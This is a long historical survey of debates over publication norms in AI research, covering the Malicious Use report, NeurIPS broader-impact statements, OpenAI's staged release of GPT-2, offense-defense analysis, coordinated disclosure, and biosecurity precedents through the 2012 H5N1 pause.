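# Publication norms for AI research, 2019–2021, and the part industry researchers played in them

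## How AI research was published before 2019, and the first calls for restraint

A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers release, when, to whom, and with what discussion of possible harm. Until the late 2010s, the dominant norm in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data, was to publish nearly everything quickly and free of charge. Between 2019 and 2021, the field tried to agree on exceptions and additions to that norm. In 2019, the AI laboratory OpenAI at first held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to discuss the effects of their work on society. In 2021, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by large technology companies, issued recommendations on responsible publication. Employees of AI companies took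 part in all these efforts, often as organizers or authors.

### How results reach the public

A new result usually appears first as a preprint, a paper that its authors post online before any outside expert has checked it. Most machine-learning preprints go on arXiv, a free server. The authors then submit the paper to a conference, where volunteer reviewers score it and more senior volunteers decide whether to accept it. Many authors also release their source code, training dataset, or trained model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model without paying to train it again.

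The parts of a research result can be released separately, so openness is a matter of degree. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a scale that runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The further along the scale a release goes, the less skill and computing power other people need to reproduce the result. Researchers were already choosing how much to release before anyone discussed misuse. Many groups published an algorithm's code without the hyperparameters, the settings that make it work well.

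Openness was the default for good reasons. It let researchers build on one another's work and carry theoretical advances into applications. The Partnership on AI counts the move to free online publication, made against pressure to use traditional closed journals, among the field's major successes. It adds that outsiders can find errors only in work they can see, and that people trying to prevent a harm need access to the research behind it. Conferences also encouraged openness. According to *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), NeurIPS adopted a code submission policy in 2019, along with a checklist on reproducibility, meaning whether others can repeat an experiment and get the same result.

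Self-interest also encouraged openness. Academic careers depend on publications, and a company that gives away software that others come to rely on can gain a lead in the market. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI researchers who did withhold results usually did so because of intellectual property concerns, for instance to stop a rival from publishing the next result first.

### Terms the debate depends on

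Dual-use research has legitimate purposes but can also be used to cause harm. In an older, narrower sense, the term refers to technology with both civilian and military uses. AI easily fits both definitions. For example, police can use surveillance software to find terrorists, and a government can use the same software to oppress its citizens. So much of the field is dual-use that the label alone is little help in deciding which papers call for caution.

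The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information, whether the information does harm by itself or enables someone to do harm. Such hazards are a problem for anyone who wants authors to write about misuse, because a careful account of how a system could be abused may serve as instructions.

Downstream consequences are the effects of research on society once others apply it. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) separates them from two older concerns, while conceding that its definitions were not yet standard:

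- Research integrity is about honesty and sound method. It covers faked data, undisclosed conflicts of interest, and papers that omit what others need to repeat the work.
- Research ethics is about how researchers conduct a study, including the welfare of its participants, their privacy, and the treatment of the workers who label the data.

Suppose a team builds a more accurate face-recognition system, reports its results truthfully, and uses only photographs of people who agreed to take part. The team has met the usual demands of integrity and ethics, but a police force may still use the system to track a persecuted minority. In the United States, institutional review boards, which approve studies on human subjects, would not normally catch this problem. They look at risks to participants, and much privately funded AI research never comes before them.

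The categories affect one another. Pressure to publish fast, which the Partnership on AI puts in a separate category called research culture, lowers the quality of papers and leaves authors less time to think about what others might do with them. People do not always agree on whether a consequence is bad, so for practical purposes the organization used "negative" only for effects that most people would regard as accidents, misuse, inappropriate applications or wider systemic harms.

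### NeurIPS and the Partnership on AI

Acceptance at NeurIPS, the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, matters a great deal to a researcher's career, so any condition the conference attaches to submission affects much of the field at once. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020, after five years of growth at roughly 40 percent a year. In 2025 its main track received 21,575 submissions and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

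The volunteers who set those conditions change each year. For the 2026 meeting, the NeurIPS Board appointed a senior program chair, who assembled the team of program chairs in discussion with the Board (NeurIPS, 2026). The general chairs picked the other organizers from nominations, recommendations and hundreds of applications, again with the Board's advice. Program chairs run the review process and can add or drop rules from one year to the next. In 2025, for example, they began rejecting papers if a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, and they reported eleven such cases.

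The Partnership on AI, or PAI, has no comparable power over authors. Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it on September 28, 2016. Apple joined as a founding member in January 2017, and by 2019 PAI had more than 100 member organizations, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*. Its purpose was to conduct research and recommend best practices on matters such as fairness, transparency and reliability. At its launch, it said it did not intend to lobby governments, Fortune (2016) reported. Civil-society groups joined early, including the research institute Data & Society (2017), which announced its membership in May 2017. PAI now describes its partners as academic, civil-society, industry and media organizations, and says in Partnership on AI's *About Us* that it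 is not a trade group.

Two of the eight principles in Partnership on AI's *Tenets* concern openness. One commits members to open research and discussion of AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications. The other calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers. Neither requires members to release code or models. Still, an organization with these commitments could not lightly recommend secrecy, and in its later work on publication it reserved restriction for rare cases.

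### The Malicious Use report, February 2018

Two proposals from early 2018 called for changes in how machine-learning researchers published. One was *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that came out of a workshop on "bad actor" risks held in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired the workshop. The report had 26 authors, 17 of whom worked at universities, mostly Oxford or Cambridge. Three were at OpenAI (Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei), two were at the security company Endgame, and the other four worked for a think tank, a philanthropic funder and a digital-rights group. Staff of Google, DeepMind and Microsoft Research attended the workshop and so could comment on the draft, though the report includes a disclaimer that participants did not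 necessarily endorse its findings.

Brundage and colleagues made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses. Researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they choose to study, and contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should adopt good practices from areas with more experience, such as computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses, national-security experts and the general public.

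Restricting publication was not among the four. It appeared further on, in a list of topics for research, as a question: should researchers ever withhold or delay findings for security reasons? The report pointed to computer security, where a person who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker before telling the public. It then named several arrangements worth studying:

- Researchers in especially sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before publication and decide on that basis how much to release.
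- A provider could keep a system on its own computers and let customers use it remotely, without handing over the code. The report called this central access licensing.
- Researchers could share some results only with organizations that met agreed standards of security and ethics.

One example was voice synthesis. Software that imitates a particular person's speech would be useful to fraudsters and propagandists, but withholding it would also make it harder for security researchers to test defenses against fake voices.

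The authors wrote that they wanted discussion and had no specific solution to propose. They acknowledged that risk assessments might be premature while AI was still rare in critical systems. They also foresaw that a company might cite misuse when its real motive was competition, and asked anyone who restricted a release to explain why in public so that others could judge those reasons.

Central access shows why that worry was reasonable. The provider can limit how fast people use the system and forbid malicious uses in its terms of service, which makes some large-scale abuse harder. But central access also keeps the underlying technology away from well-meaning outside researchers and leaves control with the provider. Some people at the workshop thought this concentration of power was the greatest danger from AI. The report mentioned their view but did not pursue it, because it covered only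 deliberate misuse.

### "It's Time to Do Something," March 2018

A month later, the Future of Computing Academy published a blog post proposing that authors say more. The academy was a group of younger computer scientists within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Its chair, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, was the first of the post's twelve authors. Nine gave only university affiliations. The other three were Bushra Anjam of Amazon, Danish Contractor of IBM Research and an Indian university, and Jason Ernst of the company RightMish and the University of Guelph.

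In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) argued that computing researchers promised benefits to society in papers, grant applications and press releases but hardly ever mentioned costs. They compared this to medical researchers describing a treatment without its side effects. They proposed that peer reviewers require every paper and proposal to consider rigorously all its reasonable broader impacts, negative as well as positive. Authors would have to support their claims with references to earlier research or reputable journalism, perhaps in a short section near the end of the paper.

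The word "reasonable" was open to interpretation. As a first test, Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that had already received significant media coverage. Under that test, someone proposing robots to care for older people at home would have to discuss possible job losses among home-care workers, of whom the United States had more than a million.

*The ethics of computer science* (Gibney, 2018) described the choice as disclosing such harms or risking rejection, and the post predicted that reviewers would turn down many papers on health and many proposals on automation as then written. If a project seemed likely to do more harm than good, the post recommended that authors first describe technologies or policies that might make it beneficial overall. If nothing could, reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal, since taxpayers should not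 fund work that hurts them, but a finished paper should still be published. The community would instead count persistent antisocial work against researchers seeking jobs or promotions, much as it does plagiarism.

The post's authors answered several objections in advance. One was that nobody can predict how people will use a technology, and they replied that researchers already made such predictions whenever they promised benefits. They expected some researchers to paste in stock paragraphs, but thought even those were better than silence. They offered no evidence for these arguments, called the effect on researchers' thinking a hypothesis, and presented the post as the start of a conversation. They acknowledged that peer review does not cover preprints, so they asked technology journalists to question researchers and companies about harms in the same way.

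The two proposals appeared close together but focused on different harms. The Malicious Use report dealt with deliberate harm and excluded indirect effects such as mass unemployment. The leading examples in the Hecht post included job losses, the erosion of privacy and damage to democracy. The remedies could also conflict, because a thorough account of possible abuses is sometimes the information that a cautious researcher would withhold. The Hecht proposal was much easier to try, because any reviewer could apply it to the next paper they reviewed. Hecht and his co-authors invited reviewers to do so and to cite the post as their justification.

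### The other "broader impacts"

The phrase "broader impacts" already had an official meaning in American science. Since 1997, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, has judged grant proposals on two criteria, intellectual merit (the potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts. *About Broader Impacts*, a University of North Texas guide, uses NSF's words to define the second as "the potential to benefit society" and help bring about desired outcomes.

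An applicant to NSF therefore describes hoped-for benefits, before doing the research, to an agency deciding whether to pay for it. The Hecht proposal also covered finished papers and called for discussing harms as well as benefits. It asked reviewers of NSF proposals to insist that the section NSF already required include negative impacts too. The National Science Board (2025), which governs NSF, recommended that the agency pursue renaming the criterion "Societal Benefits," a title that fits its definition better.

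Scientists had resisted even the request to describe benefits. According to *Science: For Science's or Society's Sake?* (2012), they called the criterion irrelevant, impossible to answer or, most often, unclear. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the requirement NeurIPS introduced in 2020 mirrored the Hecht proposal, and that the NeurIPS website linked to the post. The requirement kept the name "broader impact," which some authors took as an invitation to describe only their work's benefits.

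## 2019: GPT-2 and the argument over who gains from publication

The Malicious Use report had raised withholding research only as a question to study. A year later, on February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it, and declined to release the full version. The announcement's seven authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on the report, and Miles Brundage, its lead author, who had since joined OpenAI.

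### What OpenAI held back

GPT-2 is a language model that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. By repeating the prediction, it can write whole paragraphs. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half the samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training text, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

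The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a small version with 124 million parameters (which it first reported as 117 million). It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

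OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organizations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure," borrowing a computer security term that critics soon disputed.

In May, OpenAI settled on staged release, publishing weaker versions of a system before stronger ones while watching for misuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed in November, as Synced (2019) reported on the 5th. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected partners under a legal agreement. Four research organizations studied how convincing the text was, how extremists might use it, what biases it had, and how easily software could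 detect it.

Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation team would. OpenAI reported that people in a later Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI cited the small gain over the 774-million version as a reason to release the full model. A terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists or anarchists.

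After nine months, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does little to show whether the delay was necessary, because the public did not have access to the strongest version during that time. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

### Hype, openness and a new norm

Reactions differed by profession. Many machine-learning researchers saw a deliberate bid for media attention, according to an essay from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. People in AI policy mostly welcomed the effort to develop a norm, even if they thought this particular model was not especially risky.

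Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, responded the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He agreed with the critics that GPT-2 contained no real algorithmic leap, since it was mainly a larger version of an earlier model. But he thought they had missed the point, because people outside the field were amazed, and showing that something can be done is often a bigger step than solving the engineering problems.

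Howard estimated that another group could train a similar model for about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. He concluded that withholding the model would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which he thought was good. But it would also keep the model from small organizations while doing little to stop the attackers he feared most, foreign governments running disinformation campaigns. He thought the best defense was to let many people study and use the same tools. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

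The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was more critical. It left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to how it had gone about it:

- OpenAI had let some journalists try the full model while refusing access to the public and to academics. Alarming headlines followed, and outside experts could not check them.
- It had published a list of general risks, which fell well short of a rigorous risk assessment.
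- It had weakened a norm that put useful pressure on companies. Private laboratories already have commercial reasons to keep code and data secret, and an open research culture gives them a social reason to publish.

EFF asked OpenAI to give academic researchers full access and to consult independent experts before making such decisions. The partnerships announced in May partly met the first request, but OpenAI still chose the partners. An opposing essay, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

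Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, focused on the example OpenAI had set rather than on whether GPT-2 was dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019), she called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur," someone who tries to get others to adopt a new standard of behavior. She listed groups that had already followed it. The company Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot. The startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator that matched the size of models already public. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first held back the largest version of its model, Grover, partly because of OpenAI's argument.

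Crootof thought OpenAI had considered too few kinds of harm, since it had looked mainly at deliberate misuse and bias. She wanted researchers also to consider accidents, effects on political and economic structures, how permanent a harm would be, whether its victims would learn of it and could seek redress, and what society would lose if the work stayed unpublished. She left open who should make the judgment: the researchers, their employer, an independent board or a government.

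Crootof shared the concern, raised in the Malicious Use report, that companies might cite danger to hide a commercial motive, which she called the pretext problem. She also agreed with the report that researchers should explain publicly why they were withholding something. She thought OpenAI had met much of this standard, whereas EFF thought OpenAI's reasons were too thin to assess. Crootof had some contact with OpenAI, which thanked her for comments on a draft of its announcement. She thanked Brundage and Clark for conversations that informed her article.

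### The dinner in March 2019

Early in March, the Partnership on AI (PAI) and OpenAI co-hosted a dinner to test whether review before publication could work. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, describes the exercise. The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company that had made an advance someone might misuse. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, the code, the training data and the trained model. Groups considered breakthroughs in generating video, in finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and in conversation and reading comprehension. One of PAI's working groups later repeated the exercise.

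The guests found that a panel would need to estimate how likely and serious misuse was, what resources it would take, and what the world would lose if publication were delayed. They doubted that one company could keep a result secret permanently, since other laboratories might be close behind and news could leak. They thought it more realistic to ask how long a delay would last and what defenses others could build in that time. Many thought it easier to prevent harm when designing a project than after finishing it. A team that expects serious harm may do better not to start than to pay for the work and then keep the result secret.

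Leibowicz and colleagues also surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. Significant groups chose each of three answers, though the article gives no counts: openness is best in almost all cases, review before publication may be useful, and researchers should share risky work within trusted groups. Respondents agreed that if the field did restrict publication, it should have common rules rather than leave each organization to design its own.

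The survey suggests why OpenAI soon looked for a partner, though it is too small to show what the field believed, and its respondents were attending an event that OpenAI co-hosted. By the summer, OpenAI had begun working with PAI on questions that scientists might ask before publishing, and this work contributed to PAI's larger project on publication norms.

### The researchers who could build their own

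OpenAI's plan depended on restraint from anyone else who could train a similar model. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI found these conversations hard to arrange because they involved proprietary systems and it often didn't know whom to approach at other organizations.

Connor Leahy, a student, was the most public case. He used free computing power from Google to train a model of the same size as the full GPT-2, and announced that he would release it. On June 6, 2019, he published his reasons and asked readers to change his mind. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not persuade him, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, changed his mind in a later conversation. On June 13 Leahy announced that he would keep the model private. He now believed that someone would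 eventually build something dangerous and that researchers should by then be used to respecting one another's safety concerns, although he still did not think GPT-2 was dangerous.

The model predicted text poorly. *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) reports its results on three tests where lower scores are better, and on one of them it scored 109.47, against 8.63 for GPT-2. Leahy suspected it was no more dangerous than the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released, though someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better model. His decision therefore gave little protection, and its value was as a precedent.

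After OpenAI's August release, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, instead worked with colleagues to publish *OpenGPT-2*, a full-sized copy of GPT-2. Neither student had worked on language models before, and they put the cost of training at about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult, and that they had shown it was not. Because many others could do the same, they saw little point in withholding a tool that defenders could use. They had also tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions, without success.

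Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the Grover team, gave a fuller defense of release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). Grover writes fake news articles and also detects them. His team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Zellers made three arguments:

- The danger was limited for now. Grover could tell its own articles from human ones with 92 to 97 percent accuracy, and a propagandist would still need people to keep the text on message.
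- Copying was easy. The largest Grover model cost $35,000 to train, and a serious adversary could afford a bigger one.
- Defense required the weights. Researchers cannot study an attack properly without the strongest available model of it, and with further training Grover's weights made the best detector.

Zellers wanted community norms, though, rather than having every group decide for itself. Checking applicants took a lot of time, and his team had made up the rules on its own. He wanted the norms to encourage full reproducibility but discourage people from releasing attacks before defenses existed. He suggested that reviewers could vote on whether a team should release its weights.

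Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had at first criticized OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. Later in 2019 Salesforce released CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that lets users choose the style and subject of its text. By then Socher agreed that there were dangers, but argued that they were a reason for openness. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares CTRL to the tools of information security, which researchers need in order to expose and guard against malicious uses. Salesforce published the full model after a review that included advice from experts at PAI.

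### A framework for comparing attackers and defenders

Both sides made claims about who gains from publication. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI tried to break the question into parts in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Dafoe, like Crootof, had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement. The offense-defense balance is a term from international relations for the relative ease of attacking and defending. Shevlane and Dafoe applied the idea to knowledge, asking whether publishing a finding helps those who would misuse it more than those who would prevent misuse.

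Two cases show how the framework works. In the first, a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that lets outsiders take over a computer. In the second, a laboratory has trained a text generator like GPT-2.

Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for what each side would know without publication. Attackers may discover the knowledge themselves or get it from other attackers, and publication adds less when this is more likely. Browser flaws are plentiful, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery, so criminals may well know about a flaw already. A government might also be able to build a text generator, but a small-time fraudster probably could not. Howard and Zellers had both pointed to rich adversaries who could train their own models. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, including the many who lack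 talent and computing power.

How much publication helps defenders also depends on what they would have worked out on their own. A browser has many hidden flaws, so its maker benefits from a report of one. Misuse of a text generator is easier to foresee, and the likely defenders against it include companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and may foresee it without help. Howard's experience suggests that a warning is still useful, because few people took the threat seriously before they saw GPT-2's output. But OpenAI had already given that warning in February without releasing the weights.

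Published research helps only people who notice it, understand it and have whatever else they need to use it. A skilled attacker can use a description of a browser flaw, but almost anyone can use a ready-made program that exploits it. Publishing a text generator's weights saves others the cost of training it, but a disinformation campaign still needs accounts, readers and people to direct the text.

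Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. The Grover team found that generated articles were harder to detect if an attacker first ran them through the detector and kept only those that passed. The detector regained its accuracy only after training on many such articles. This weakens the argument that publishing a generator is safe because it can also serve as a detector.

Publication may lead more people to work on a defense. A browser's maker has engineers whose job is to fix flaws in the browser. Nobody has the same duty to fix the effects of generated text, though access to Grover and GPT-2 drew dozens of research teams to the problem.

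**Whether a good solution exists.** Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks. For generated text, the most discussed remedy was automatic detection. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. OpenAI considered this too low for the detector to be used on its own, and thought a working system might need accuracy of 99.9 percent or more.

Even an accurate detector of machine-written text can be wrong about most of the articles it flags, because most text is genuine. Suppose 10,000 of a million articles are machine-written, and a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. It correctly flags 9,500 machine-written articles, but it also flags 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six of the flagged articles are genuine. At 99.9 percent accuracy, about one in eleven would be.

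Some solutions are easier to spread than others. Browsers often update themselves, so a repair reaches most users with little effort. A social-media company could likewise install a detector centrally, if a good one existed. Without one, people would have to change how they read. Telling the public to trust text less is easy, but it may lead people to doubt true reports as well.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought this difference was typical of AI. Software flaws are in machines, while AI systems often exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which nobody wants to give up. A program that checked every call for fake voices would be expensive, raise false alarms, and might require surveillance of private conversations.

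### The "Goldilocks zone," and why "someone else will publish" does not count

Publication makes the most difference to people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. People with very little skill cannot use the result, and people with a great deal could have found it themselves.

The size of this zone depends on the finding. It extends upward to include almost every expert if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and downward to include novices if the publication contains a ready-made tool. Different parts of an AI paper can also help different people. A new insight is most useful to strong researchers who were already close to it. Code is most useful to weaker researchers, since strong ones can often rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who could run the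 model but could not pay to train it. For GPT-2, that meant anyone without the roughly $50,000 and the skill needed for training, including petty fraudsters and most academics.

Researchers often argue that holding a result back is pointless because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left this argument out of their analysis and asked researchers to consider what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise each group could cite the others as its reason to publish, and the field would release something that every group thought dangerous.

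OpenAI did not follow this rule. When it released the 355-million-parameter version in May, its reasons included how likely others were to publish and how soon. The Brown students relied on the same argument, and Leahy came to reject it. But a group that ignores what others will do and holds back alone loses the credit for its work and may prevent nothing. The rule makes most sense if the field can agree on common limits, as the researchers surveyed after the PAI dinner wanted.

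Shevlane and Dafoe also advised against judging a paper only by the weaknesses of its own model. One objection to OpenAI's caution was that GPT-2 was a poor tool for propaganda because its text was hard to steer. But Grover and CTRL, both released within the year, let users steer the text by supplying details such as a headline.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded, by reasoning from examples, that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their framework has no numerical weights, so two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about the overall effect. It also leaves out accidents, unemployment and the general benefits of science. They accepted that those benefits could justify publishing something that was bad for security, and offered the framework as only one input to a decision.

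### Whom to notify

The browser example follows coordinated (or responsible) disclosure, the computer-security practice that the Malicious Use report had pointed to. The finder reports the flaw privately, the maker prepares a fix, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed delay. The goal is always to publish, because publication lets users protect themselves and teaches other programmers what to avoid.

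Security researchers built up their norms of openness over decades, under significant pressure from industry, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). They came to distrust "security through obscurity," the practice of relying on attackers not to know about a weakness. Zellers used the phrase to criticize secrecy in AI. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, pointed out that delays in computer security often last only about a month, much shorter than OpenAI's.

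Both sides in the GPT-2 dispute drew on computer security. OpenAI used the field's term for a cautious release. Howard cited its warning about "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare, and said he did not want AI researchers to treat such surprises as acceptable. Advocates of release adopted the field's case for openness.

EFF thought the comparison useless. OpenAI had no software maker to inform and, in February, no date for full release. EFF also argued that no fixed period of secrecy would reduce the danger, which would only grow as powerful institutions copied the work. OpenAI later answered the objection about full release, but still nobody could fix the problem.

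The Partnership on AI ran into the same difficulty with realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human vision, so no company can fix it. A laboratory could warn researchers who work on detection, but anyone can claim to be such a researcher. Checking those claims takes work and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Even asking around for the right people may reveal that the dangerous technology exists.

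Coordinated disclosure can be hard even when the right people are known. Meltdown and Spectre were flaws in the design of computer processors, which nobody could quickly replace, so software companies had to find ways around them. PAI studied the episode in *What Responsible AI Can Learn From the Race to Fix Meltdown and Spectre* (2021). TechTarget reported that deciding whom to tell was one of the main problems. Legal and competitive concerns had discouraged companies from talking to one another, but cooperation improved after a Google engineer explained Google's workaround to Microsoft and other rivals.

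The companies kept Spectre secret for seven months. It came out a week before the planned date, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux, an operating system whose code is public (Willison, *How the industry-breaking Spectre bug stayed secret for seven months*). *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) adds that one vendor had quietly released fixes early. Still, most of the preparation was done in time. Microsoft had fixes for 41 of the 45 versions of Windows it then supported, according to Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*.

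The episode supports a limited use of the analogy. Secrecy gave time to a group of companies that could each do something about the problem. OpenAI's closest equivalent to that group was its four research partners, who could study the effects of GPT-2 but could not make society immune to them.

In 2003, a computer-security researcher followed his field's habit of publishing flaws and described how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The flaw had no cheap repair, since the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe used the case to warn AI researchers against borrowing another field's habits without checking whether its remedies were available. They recommended studying several fields, including biosecurity.

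The comparison with software vulnerabilities works better for faults in an AI model than for harmful things the model does well, because a faulty model has a developer to notify. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed a process for disclosing such faults in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). AI models are still harder to repair than ordinary software. CSET advised security staff to expect slower and less complete fixes, partly because customers adapt models and a weakness may exist in only one customer's version.

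### How the fears have aged

OpenAI was right that generated text would become cheap. By 2024, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 from scratch for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), while the Brown students had needed about $50,000. Much larger models were also free to download by then. Keeping GPT-2's weights private could only have delayed wide access.

OpenAI was less successful at predicting when the harm would come. It had thought misuse might occur in 2019 but had found no strong evidence of any by November. In 2024, Clark compared the problem to that of a financial trader who is right about what will happen but wrong about when. The critics were only partly vindicated. Zellers was right that GPT-2 and Grover were too weak to do much damage, but he had also warned that the real danger lay in bigger models, and those followed quickly.

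By 2026, the argument about early access had moved to models that can find flaws in software. These models fit the analogy to vulnerability disclosure better than GPT-2 did, because there is usually a software maker to notify, though older, unsupported systems may have nobody left to repair them. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the case for coordinating disclosure nationally and internationally, now that AI systems in both the United States and China can discover vulnerabilities. Aspen Digital argues that individual organizations, however good their intentions, should not decide who gets advance access to such models, and calls for standard practices set through public debate.

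## 2019–2021: Should AI borrow the rules of biosecurity?

Coordinated disclosure works best for flaws that somebody can fix. For research that is hard to make safe, some writers on AI looked to the life sciences, where scientists had long argued over whether to publish work that might help someone start an epidemic. These writers were interested in biosafety levels, institutional review boards, and a US government board that advises on publication.

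### Biosafety levels, review boards and the NSABB

Biosafety levels protect laboratory workers and the surrounding public from infection. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) explained them to machine-learning researchers in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*. Bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sort microorganisms into risk groups, each with its own precautions. People work at an open bench at level 1, but at level 4, the level for Ebola, they wear special clothing and enter through an airlock. A laboratory safety officer enforces the rules, and outside auditors visit, usually at random times. The levels govern how people handle organisms and do not cover publication.

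Institutional review boards protect people who take part in studies. A board exempts proposals with minimal risk, gives a quick review to those with slightly more, and examines the rest in full. It asks whether the risks to participants are reasonable given the expected benefits and whether the researchers have chosen participants fairly. It can also suspend a study it has approved.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which can only give advice, deals more directly with publication. Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing*, an analysis from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, covers its history. After someone mailed anthrax to US senators and news organizations in 2001, a National Academies committee recommended creating such a board, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set it up in 2005. Within months, HHS asked the board about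 a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, and the board unanimously recommended full publication. In 2007 it listed seven types of dual-use research that deserved particular concern, all involving changes that would help a pathogen overcome the immune system or other barriers to infection.

### Bird flu, 2011–2012

In 2011 the board advised against full publication for the first time, in the case of two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each produced modified viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use in place of people in flu studies. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 might start a pandemic naturally. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH)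 had helped fund both projects, and the papers were under review at Science and Nature.

The official statements on the case appear in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In December 2011, the NSABB unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and details that would let others repeat the experiments. It also wanted the papers to explain the public health benefits and the safety measures taken. HHS asked the authors and editors to follow this advice and said the government was working on a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need.

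On January 20, 2012, the researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments that made the virus spread more easily. Richards reported 39 signatories in *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*. US agencies said they would observe the pause too, and the journals held back the papers.

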